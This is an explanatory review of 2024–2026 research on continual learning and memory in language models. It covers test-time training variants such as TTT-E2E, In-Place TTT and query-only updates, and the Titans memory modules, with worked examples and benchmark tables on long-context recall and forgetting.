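# Research on memory and continual learning in language models, 2024 to 2026, and whether it points to gradual progress

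## What continual learning is and why it is called a missing ingredient

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from new experience without losing the abilities it already had. People do this routinely. An accountant in her third year at a firm works faster than in her first month, knows which clients send their papers late, and can still read a balance sheet. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly stop learning when their developers finish training them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes the models in use as "mostly static artifacts", poorly matched to a world that keeps producing new information.

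From 2024 to 2026, researchers steadily published methods meant to change this. They differ mainly in where they store what a model learns during use.

### Weights and the context window

A language model holds information in two places. One is its weights, the numbers that are set during training. Training begins with random weights and runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have predicted the next token better. This adjustment is called a gradient step. After trillions of tokens, the weights store grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, spread across the whole network.

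The other place is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The model uses this text without changing its weights. In a Transformer, the standard design, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in the window and keeps them in a temporary cache. To produce the next token, it compares its current state with the keys and draws on the values of the tokens that match.

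Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a much-repeated comparison in an October 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*. He likened knowledge in a model's weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and text in the context window to "working memory". His host, Dwarkesh Patel, quantified the difference using Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights can store roughly 0.07 bits per training token in those weights, while its cache takes up about 320 kilobytes per token in the context window, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage and are little guide to how much of it is useful, but they fit the common experience that a model answers questions about a book far better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

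Models can learn a good deal through in-context learning, which means adapting to examples or instructions in the context window without any change to the trained weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this famous in 2020. A model shown a few examples of an invented notation, for instance, will often use it correctly for the rest of the session. When the session ends, the context window is cleared and the adaptation is lost.

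Text in the context window normally doesn't change a model's weights, because running a model and training it are separate processes and a deployed model only runs. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the news outlet Transformer in January 2026, explained that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software around it has saved notes in a database and pasted them back into the context window.

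Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed. *When Memories Get Good* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, says that attempts to update weights during use usually either damage old abilities or allow only very small changes, since one day's work yields little useful data. Keeping separate weights for each user is expensive. Hostile users could teach a model to be racist. A model that keeps changing after release may also no longer be the one that passed its safety tests, a point Transformer's article credits to the computer scientist Yejin Choi. Karpathy attributes the gap to language models having no equivalent of sleep, during which people seem to distil the day's events into the brain.

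### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old abilities caused by training on new material. Researchers described it in small neural networks in 1989. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the goal of continual learning as keeping the total expected error low over a series of tasks learned one after another, when the data from earlier tasks are mostly unavailable. But a gradient step on the current task reduces the error on that task alone. Since all the tasks share the same weights, a change that helps the new task can severely damage performance on an old one, and this damage can't be detected from the current data.

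Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting remains for large models. The researcher Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. In Lampinen's account, new learning disrupts earlier learning less in larger and better-trained networks. But Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which larger models forgot more during fine-tuning, though later work found that part of such losses could be recovered. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in that claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that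 learn continuously.

Forgetting is one side of a trade-off between stability and plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. A model with fixed weights is perfectly stable but can't learn by changing those weights, while a model that trains freely on whatever arrives learns new data but forgets earlier tasks. A slower failure, called loss of plasticity, occurs when the changes left by earlier learning make a network less and less able to learn anything further.

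Stability means keeping what is still useful. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) counts a drop on an old task as a failure only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. A model that still names a former prime minister as the current one has kept a fact it should have replaced. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls this error "catastrophic memorizing".

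The same paper measures the two sides by testing the model on every task after each stage of learning. Backward transfer is the model's score on an earlier task after the final stage minus its score just after learning that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. A negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer is the score on a task just before the model trains on it minus the original model's score, which shows whether earlier learning helped with the new task. A model that never updates scores zero on both, so a report that a method "does not forget" means little without knowing how much the model learned.

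### What changes when a system learns

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of AI agents on linked professional assignments, write all these forms of learning as a single update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The stored state s is part of the harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, saved notes, skills and tools. The experience e may include training examples, records of what an agent did and the results, and any feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes, and n counts the updates. A chatbot that saves notes between sessions changes s but not θ, while one that saves nothing starts each session with the same θ and s.

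The main families of methods differ in which term they change and in how long the change lasts.

| Family | What experience changes | What becomes of the change |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning alone | Only the contents of the window | It disappears with the session |
| Test-time training (gradient steps on the input the model is currently handling) | Some of θ, or an adaptive memory that counts as part of s | Some systems discard it before the next input; others could keep it |
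| Learned long-term memory modules | A small network beside the main model, which updates while the main model stays fixed | It lasts as long as the system keeps that network's state |
| Nested learning and sleep-like consolidation | Parts of the model that change at different speeds, with recent learning moving into lasting weights | The slow parts hold it longest |
| Continual fine-tuning | θ, through further training | It lasts until later training overwrites it |
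| Memory outside the weights | s, while θ stays fixed | It lasts, and people can read, correct or delete it |

Test-time training shows why the last column matters. A model may take thousands of gradient steps while working through a long document, which is learning by any ordinary definition. If the system then resets the weights, the model starts the next document without anything it learned from the previous one. Zhao and colleagues therefore count test-time training as a contribution to continual learning only when the system keeps useful adaptations for later work.

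The rule is broad. Older research assumed that learning meant gradient steps on the weights in a training phase before release, and Hou and colleagues treat each part of that assumption as a choice. *Panini* (2026), which proposes a structured external memory, even classes in-context learning as a form of continual learning. This breadth makes it easier to compare methods, but it also means that very different achievements are all called continual learning.

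### Four abilities under one name

The most modest of these abilities is using a long text. Researchers often check it with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they plant one detail in a long document and ask the model to retrieve it. A model can pass with a million tokens in its context window and still be no better at any later task.

Absorbing new facts requires more, because the facts have to outlast the session and connect with the model's existing knowledge. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, the system should revise outdated beliefs, combine a new fact with older knowledge, use the fact when a question only hints at it, and recognise what it still does not know. A system that can only recite the sentence containing the fact meets none of these requirements.

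Acquiring a skill is different again, because the model has to handle cases that were not in its examples, whether the task is using an unfamiliar tool or working out figures from a company's accounts. Similarly, a person who has memorised a software manual may still be slow at using the software.

Continual learning can also mean improving at a job over months. Patel's example is an AI video editor that, after half a year, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Without a labelled set of training examples, such an editor would have to notice for itself what went wrong, decide which lessons to keep, and apply them to work that differs a little every week. Tests of memory do not measure this ability. Zhao and colleagues note that LoCoMo, a widely used memory test, consists of questions about long earlier conversations and does not check whether the remembered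 material improves later work. On their own test, which requires agents to build on earlier assignments, the best system passed fewer than half the levels.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives direct evidence that a method can do well on one of these four abilities and poorly on another. It tested eight methods on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Methods that rewrite the prompt picked up each new task quickly but then did worse on later ones. Training the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs let it accumulate skills across unrelated subjects but left it slow to correct outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at correcting those facts. Methods that compress the context saved computation but added little ability to learn new tasks. The model is small by current standards and the ranking may not hold for larger ones, but a good result on one ability is still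 weak evidence about the other three.

### Why Patel and others call it missing

When people call continual learning the missing ingredient of general AI, they usually mean the ability to get better at a job. Patel made this case in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the show. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and complained that they did not improve. A model could pick up his taste within a session after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost that understanding by the next session. He compared writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note and giving the next one a page of advice. Summaries of earlier work also lose too much. His coding assistant would undo an improvement they had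 worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

In a sequel, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a biologist who spends part of her day judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs contain too many small tasks like this for anyone to build a training set for each. Karpathy likewise listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons nobody would yet hire an AI agent as an intern. According to Transformer's article, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that this lack is a major bottleneck.

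Others doubt that the gap is so special. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's first essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could in principle imitate. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but he regarded both as differences of degree, and both were already shrinking. He also thought that models were running into other limits first on most useful tasks. Lampinen adds that a given goal may not require continual learning at all, since a model may produce new results in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently.

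### Granular and lumpy progress

Many modest improvements could close the gap if Greenblatt is right that it is one of degree, but modest improvements to existing methods may never be enough if models need a kind of learning that none of those methods provides. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation in general consists mostly of many small and fairly independent advances, so the overall rate looks steady and even the rare large advance moves the total only a little.

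Progress of that sort is granular, meaning that it consists of many small advances, none of which accounts for most of the gain. Progress is lumpy when one or a few insights account for most of it. Neither word refers to speed, so a rapid series of small advances is still granular. Some views fall in between: Karpathy, according to Transformer's article, thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, while Patel expects an early, partial version that several companies then improve.

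The number of papers does not settle which kind of progress this is, because papers record effort and ideas, while the definitions concern gains in ability. Research can advance for years without such a gain. Before the atomic bomb, years of small advances in physics and engineering produced no nuclear explosion until the first device worked. A steady flow of papers on memory and learning would be expected if the ability were arriving in small steps, but a similar flow would be expected if hundreds of researchers were looking for an idea that none of them had yet found. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask whether the gains build on one another, and whether they include getting better at a job or only recalling long texts.

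## Test-time training: changing the weights while the model reads

A model that uses test-time training takes gradient steps on a text while reading it, which stores some of the text in its weights. Most of this research aims to process long texts with less computation. Full attention, the standard Transformer mechanism, uses every earlier token and recalls details well, but its computation per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks keep computation per token constant by compressing earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, but they make poorer use of very long texts. Weights are also a fixed-size memory, and ordinary training shows that gradient steps can compress an enormous amount of text into them.

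Fast weights, an idea from the 1980s, are the weights that change while the model reads, and slow weights are the ones that stay fixed after training.

### The 2024 test-time training layer

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced attention with a layer that uses a small network as its memory of the text. This network is a single matrix in their TTT-Linear design and has two layers in TTT-MLP.

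For each token, slow weights compute a key, a value and a query, as they do in attention. The layer then takes a gradient step that brings the memory's output for the key closer to the value, measured by squared error. This objective is called key-value binding. The layer feeds the query into the updated memory and passes the output to the rest of the model. The memory holds all the keys and values in the same few weights, instead of in a growing cache as attention does.

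Learning happens at two levels. The inner loop updates the memory by gradient steps as the model reads. The outer loop is the training before release, which adjusts the slow weights so that the model predicts the next token well while the inner loop is running. The outer loop therefore determines what the keys and values contain, and so what the memory retains from a text. It also sets the memory's initial weights.

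A very small memory is enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. Let W be a 2×2 matrix of zeros, which recalls a value by multiplying a key, and let the update be

W ← W + 0.5(v − Wk)kᵀ

The expression in brackets is the error, the value to be stored minus what the memory now returns. Multiplying by kᵀ sends the correction to the part of the matrix that this key reads. (The gradient of the squared error has a factor of 2, so this update is a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25.)

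To store v = (2, 1) under k = (1, 0), the layer first looks up k in the memory and gets (0, 0). The error is therefore (2, 1). The layer writes half of this error into the matrix under k, so the matrix's rows become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Looking up k now gives (1, 0.5), which is half of v. Repeating the step would give (1.5, 0.75), since each repetition halves the remaining error.

Now the layer stores (0, 0) under another key, (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction as (1, 0). The memory returns (0.6, 0.3) for this key, so the error is (−0.6, −0.3). After the update the rows are (0.82, −0.24) and (0.41, −0.12), and recall with the key (1, 0) has dropped by 18%, from (1, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.41). This loss is called interference, and the same process causes catastrophic forgetting in a large network. The key (0, 1) would not have caused it, because it is at right angles to (1, 0).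 But a 2×2 matrix has room for only two keys at right angles, and when the layer reads a long document, it stores far more keys than even a large matrix has room for at right angles.

The outer loop can reduce interference by learning keys that overlap less. Sun and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On books, the predictions of Mamba, a leading recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while those of the test-time training models and a Transformer kept improving up to 32,000.

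Much of TTT-Linear's gain over linear attention came from updating the weights often. Linear attention is a form of attention that uses less compute and compresses the past into a fixed-size store. A test-time training layer is identical to it if the memory is a matrix that starts at zero and the layer computes every gradient at those starting weights. (Later work found that more elaborate key-value-binding memories also act as a kind of linear attention.) In the smallest model, a version equivalent to linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The finished TTT-Linear reached 11.09. The largest single improvement, 1.70, came from computing gradients at weights updated every 16 tokens, instead of at the starting weights for the whole 2,048-token text.

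Frequent updates are slow on modern chips because each update has to wait for the one before. Sun and colleagues rearranged the computation to make training more than five times faster, but TTT-MLP still lost a lot of time moving its weights in and out of the chip's memory. They left open whether giving a model a larger memory would ever be worth the extra time.

### TTT-E2E: learning from the next token

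Key-value binding trains each memory on its own task, and doing that task well may not help the model predict text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, replaced that task with the whole model's objective. The inner loop of their method, TTT-E2E, minimises the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

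The model reads a long text as follows:

1. It reads a mini-batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one, using attention over a sliding window of the latest 8,000 tokens or so.
2. It averages the loss over the mini-batch and takes one gradient step on part of its weights.
3. It reads the next mini-batch with the updated weights, and so on to the end of the text.

In symbols, the weights after mini-batch i are

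Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the mini-batch)

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t and η is the learning rate. A model can do this with any starting weights W₀, and earlier researchers had tried it with ordinary pretrained models under the name dynamic evaluation. Ordinary training, however, chooses W₀ to minimise the loss of a model that never changes, ℓₜ(W₀). The outer loop of TTT-E2E chooses W₀ to minimise ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁), the loss after all the updates so far. Since Wᵢ₋₁ is itself the result of gradient steps that began at W₀, the training algorithm has to work out how a change in W₀ would have altered each of those steps. This requires gradients of gradients.

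A toy experiment shows how much this preparation matters. Tandon and colleagues removed all attention from a small Transformer, so it had access only to the current token, and tested it on texts of 128 tokens. Gradient steps during reading helped only slightly when the model had been trained in the ordinary way. When the outer loop had prepared the starting weights for those steps, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

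The other design choices deal with speed, stability and forgetting. Updating the weights after every token is slow and can make them unstable, while mini-batches much larger than 1,000 tokens raise the loss. The sliding window has to be at least as long as a mini-batch, because the weights store nothing from the current mini-batch until it ends. The inner loop changes only the MLPs, the parts of each Transformer block that process each token separately, because changing the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable.

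Only the last quarter of the blocks change. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three of them did not store enough for the model to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve did about as well. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed during reading, to protect what the model learned in training. All the MLPs are narrower than usual to keep the total number of weights the same.

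Tandon and colleagues converted a key-value-binding design into TTT-E2E step by step to find which changes helped. They used models with 760 million weights and texts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention without test-time training | 2.827 |
| Key-value binding | 2.818 |
| Key-value binding with a simpler way of reading the memory | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss in place of key-value binding | 2.806 |
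| TTT-E2E, with larger MLPs updated in fewer blocks | 2.805 |

The total improvement is 0.022, so the model gives the correct token about 2% more probability on average. More than half of that came from changing the inner-loop objective. The updates matter far more than the altered architecture, which scored 2.825 with the gradient steps switched off. The last change made no real difference at this length, but it increased the number of updated weights from 18 million to 88 million and halved the time needed to read a text. At 8,000 tokens the sliding window covers the whole text, so the baseline in the first row effectively uses full attention. Test-time training therefore improved predictions even when the model could already look back at the whole text.

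### What TTT-E2E gained and what it lost

In their main experiment, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens and compared them on books at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E's loss improved with context length as full attention's did, and stayed slightly lower throughout. The recurrent designs Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the texts got longer. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed its input 2.7 times faster than full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip, because its work per token does not grow with context length.

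Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss over full attention comes from the early part of each text. It is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has taken a gradient step, so this part of the gain does not come from learning from the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will take care of the rest, while fixed weights have to suit every position. The comparison with plain sliding-window attention is better evidence of learning. At 128,000 tokens, sliding-window attention alone had the highest loss of all the methods, and adding TTT-E2E to it produced the lowest.

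TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention also shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights. Beyond that it stayed roughly steady, declining slightly in a way that Tandon and colleagues expect to disappear in larger models. In a limited test of writing, they gave each model 8,000 tokens of a book and had it continue for another 8,000, with TTT-E2E taking gradient steps on its own output. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, assigned higher probability to the TTT-E2E continuations than to those from full attention, which suggests at least that learning from its own text did not seriously harm the TTT-E2E model's writing.

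TTT-E2E is slow to train at short lengths, where developers do most of their training. At 8,000 tokens, it trained 3.4 times more slowly than full attention because it has to compute gradients of gradients. At 128,000 tokens, it trained 1.2 times faster. Starting from an ordinary pretrained model might avoid most of the extra training time, but Tandon and colleagues left that for later work.

The largest weakness is recall of details. In pass-key retrieval, an easy kind of needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find a number planted in irrelevant text. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 3-billion-weight models.

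| Length of text | Share inside an 8K window | Full attention | Sliding window only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32K | 25% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128K | 6.25% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E found the number about as often as the number was inside the sliding window. Its updated weights held almost nothing that could help find numbers outside it. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant, and a planted number is irrelevant by design. But people often want details from a long document that looked unimportant on first reading, such as a date in a contract.

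A later experiment helps explain how a model can predict a text better without remembering its contents. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied plain gradient steps to released models that had no outer-loop training to prepare them, using a window of 2,000 tokens. On books of 32,000 tokens, the loss of three models with standard attention fell by 5 to 8%. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, the steps lowered the loss from 3.093 to 2.922, whereas letting the unchanged model see all 32,000 tokens lowered it only to 3.091. But on eight tests that needed information from outside the window, the updated weights recovered none of the accuracy the models had lost when Saka cut the text short. The models had learned the author's vocabulary and style, which help predict almost every token, but not the facts needed to answer a question. In models that use linear attention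 in most of their blocks, the loss fell by less than 1%, probably because those blocks already adapt to the text in a similar way.

A model that stores text in its weights can still recall it well. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a faster update rule with a separate learning rate and momentum for every token. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, it kept pass-key accuracy above 90% on texts eight times as long as those in training. Other retrieval tests are harder. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, let all the layers of a model share one memory, so that an early layer can read what a later layer stored from the previous stretch of text. Their 760-million-weight model averaged 27.9% on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks including several kinds of needle search. That was the best result among the fixed-size-memory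 models they tested, and 2.1 points above a version with separate memories. The losses of their four test-time training models differed by less than 0.005, so a small difference in loss is a poor guide to retrieval.

### Adding test-time training to existing models

TTT-E2E and the 2024 layer were both tested on models trained from scratch, which is a serious obstacle to using them in large models that are already trained. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the standard architecture, including its attention layers. Each MLP ends with a matrix that turns its internal activity into an output. In selected blocks, In-Place TTT uses this matrix as the fast weights and the internal activity as the key.

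In-Place TTT also changes the value. Suppose a document contains "the guide's name is Ana", and "the guide's name is" appears again later. In the 2024 layer, the value stored at "is" comes from the word "is" itself, which doesn't help predict "Ana". In-Place TTT computes the value from the tokens that follow, so a similar key later retrieves something close to "Ana". Feng and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, storing the next token raises the model's score for the correct continuation, while storing the current token has almost no effect on it. The model updates the matrix only after finishing a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, so no token influences its own prediction.

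The update is W ← W + ηvkᵀ, which omits the subtraction of Wk used in the worked example. The writes add up, so a computer can calculate them in parallel. In the 2×2 memory, storing (0, 0) under the overlapping key would leave the earlier recall unchanged. But a new value stored under an old key would be added to the old value instead of replacing it, so the memory could no longer correct itself.

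Feng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. On RULER, the method raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000, which is twice the length of the longest training texts. At 4,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy by half a point. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points at 64,000 tokens and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7, though the gain for Qwen3-14B was only 1.2 points when both versions also used a standard technique for extending the context window. These are modest improvements to models that already handle long texts fairly well, but they are more useful evidence than a larger gain in a tiny model would be, because both versions received the same extra training.

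Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the stored value again. Their method, TTT-NTP, uses the model's own internal state at the next position. That state combines the next token with everything before it, so it contains more context than the token alone. Before the model answers, TTT-NTP also fits the matrix to as many as 8,192 tokens of the prompt in a single calculation, which corrects for overlap between keys, instead of adding up separate writes. When Ouyang and colleagues left out that correction, the most frequent keys swamped the rest, which is the same interference as in the worked example on a much larger scale. The average RULER score of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 12.6%, compared with 55.8% for the original model.

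The full method raised average RULER scores at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.6 points and Mistral-7B gained 3.7. The test had only 215 questions, so these gains are about twelve and eight more correct answers, and chance may explain part of them. The original models scored about 26%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

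In the same experiments, In-Place TTT scored between 1.7 and 8.5 points below the original model on RULER for all four models. The tests differed from those of Feng and colleagues in three important ways, so the results don't necessarily contradict theirs. First, Ouyang and colleagues used between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens of extra training, a small fraction of the 35 billion Feng and colleagues used. With so little training, further training without fast weights also hurt three of the four models. Second, Ouyang and colleagues compared each method with the original model, while Feng and colleagues compared two models with equal extra training. Third, Ouyang and colleagues' version of In-Place TTT computed the stored value from internal states near each token, whereas the original computes it from the tokens' basic embeddings.

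The results suggest that the choice of value matters. When Ouyang and colleagues held everything else fixed, storing the next state beat storing blends of several neighbouring states by at least five points at every length. But they have not shown that In-Place TTT fails when it gets the amount of training its designers intended.

### Query-only test-time training

The methods above store the text in weights. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, instead used gradient steps to help full attention retrieve what is already in its cache. They trace many failures on long texts to what they call score dilution. Attention gives each earlier token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so the tokens share a fixed total. Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than that of every other token. Among 100 others it receives about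 60% of the attention, but among 10,000 it receives only about 1.5%. To keep it at 60%, the lead would have to grow from 5 to 9.6, and in general the lead needed to keep the same share grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

Having the model write out more reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because it writes each reasoning token with the same diluted attention. Bansal and colleagues propose changing the queries, the vectors that a model compares with the stored keys. The model reads the whole text once and caches its keys and values. It then takes 32 gradient steps on the next-token loss, each on a random span of 128 tokens, updating only the matrices that produce queries. The cached keys and values stay valid, so the model doesn't have to reread the text. A single step that updated all the weights over the whole text would take more compute than generating a new text of the same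 length.

The 32 steps took about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning, so the two methods could be compared fairly. Query-only training did better on average. For Qwen3-4B it added 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on parts of ZeroScrolls, another collection of tasks on long documents. On questions about long dialogues, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 43.6%. Gains were small in summarisation, where finding the relevant passage is not the main difficulty.

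The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Bansal and colleagues proved that a gradient step moves a query towards the relevant key, but their proof uses a loss that already identifies the relevant key, while the actual method trains on random spans without that information. In their synthetic tests, the relevant tokens still kept more attention after the updates, so the steps apparently help anyway. How reliably they help is less clear. When Ouyang and colleagues tried the method on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, it changed average RULER scores by between −4.7 and +0.6 points, and LongBench-v2 scores by +0.9 and −1.4. A follow-up, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), has the model select relevant spans before training on them, and reports that choosing the right spans is a key part of making such training work.

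### What happens to the updates afterwards

In the standard setup, the system discards the updates when the text ends. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights after every document so that information from one doesn't leak into the next, and Ouyang and colleagues restore the original matrix after each answer. Cai and colleagues reset their shared memory to its starting weights between texts. This is not yet continual learning by the standard of Zhao and colleagues.

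The reset happens partly because the outer loop prepares starting weights for one text at a time, and its training doesn't reward memories for being useful in the next text. Tandon and colleagues note that people don't constantly reset their minds, and they cite an experiment in which a robot's control system improved much more when it kept its updates. However, a robot at one workstation meets nearly the same situation from one moment to the next.

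Keeping the updates is much harder when the material changes. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a model with an unusually large set of fast weights. These weights adapted to six kinds of text in turn, including mathematics, law, medical papers and patents, without being reset. The model quickly got better at predicting each kind, but later material often overwrote the gains.

Saka also tried to store particular facts by repeatedly training models to predict the next token in sentences that stated them. The models then recalled 30% of the facts in ordinary chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in the context window. Their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 36 to 38 points. A different training objective left the mathematics score unchanged. Saka trained a model to give the same answers without a stated rule as it had given with the rule in its prompt,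 and it then applied the rule as well as it had with the prompt.

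## Learned long-term memory modules

Test-time training turns part of an ordinary model into its memory. Other researchers add a separate memory component, of which there are two main kinds. The first is a small network that learns from the current text by changing its weights as the model reads. The second is a huge table of vectors that are learned in training and stay fixed during use. The model reads a few entries for each token, which gives it more room for what it learned in training. A table helps with continual learning only if someone can later change its entries without disturbing the rest.

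### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over a short stretch of text with a small MLP that serves as long-term memory. Like the 2024 test-time training layer, this memory learns by key-value binding, so its loss is the squared error between a token's value and the memory's output for that token's key.

Behrouz and colleagues treat the gradient of this loss as a measure of surprise, since people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. If the memory already returns v, the gradient is zero and there is nothing to write. The further off the memory is, the larger the change. The full update has two lines:

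Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change the model writes into the memory's weights. θ sets how much the current surprise contributes to that change. Momentum, η, sets how much of the previous change carries over, and decay, α, sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes all three from the current token, so it can learn to clear the memory when the subject changes. The 2024 layer had neither momentum nor decay.

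Suppose an empty memory has to store the value 2 under some key, each write corrects half the error, the momentum factor η is 0.5 and the decay rate α is 0.1. The first write brings recall to 1. If the following tokens cause no surprise and have unrelated keys, momentum still adds 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, while decay removes a tenth of the stored value at each step. Recall therefore rises to 1.4 and then 1.51, drops to 1.48 and continues to fade.

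Behrouz and colleagues introduced momentum so that the memory would also store what comes just after a surprising moment, when the gradient may already be small. In the example, however, momentum continues the earlier write, which strengthens the memory of the surprising token but adds nothing about the tokens after it.

Titans combines its long-term memory with attention in three ways. In memory as context (MAC), the model splits the text into segments, queries the memory with each one, and places the results in front of the segment. Attention then processes both together, and its output updates the memory. In memory as gate (MAG), the memory and sliding-window attention process the same tokens in parallel, and a learned gate combines their outputs. In memory as layer (MAL), the tokens pass through the memory and then through attention, as in most earlier hybrids of recurrent layers and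 attention. All three designs also add a few learned vectors to the start of the input, which hold knowledge about the task and are the same for every text.

The most striking results are on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested them on up to 16,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at 16,000 tokens, when the hidden detail was a pass key, a number or a word.

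| Model | Pass key | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| 2024 test-time training layer | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory without attention | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, MAC | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Titans, MAG | 97.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Titans, MAL | 97.8 | 96.4 | 90.4 |

The comparison includes no Transformer with full attention, and none of the rival designs uses attention. A fair test therefore compares them with the Titans memory on its own, which still outperformed them by a wide margin.

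It is hard to say which part of the design produced that margin. Averaged over the three tests and all four lengths, the memory on its own scored 92.7% and the 2024 layer about 50%. Removing momentum lowered the memory's average by 5.6 points, removing decay by 7.1, and replacing the MLP with a single matrix by 7.3. Together with two other removals that had smaller effects, these losses add up to about 23 points, roughly half the gap. Removing several parts at once might lower the score by more than that sum, but Behrouz and colleagues changed only one at a time.

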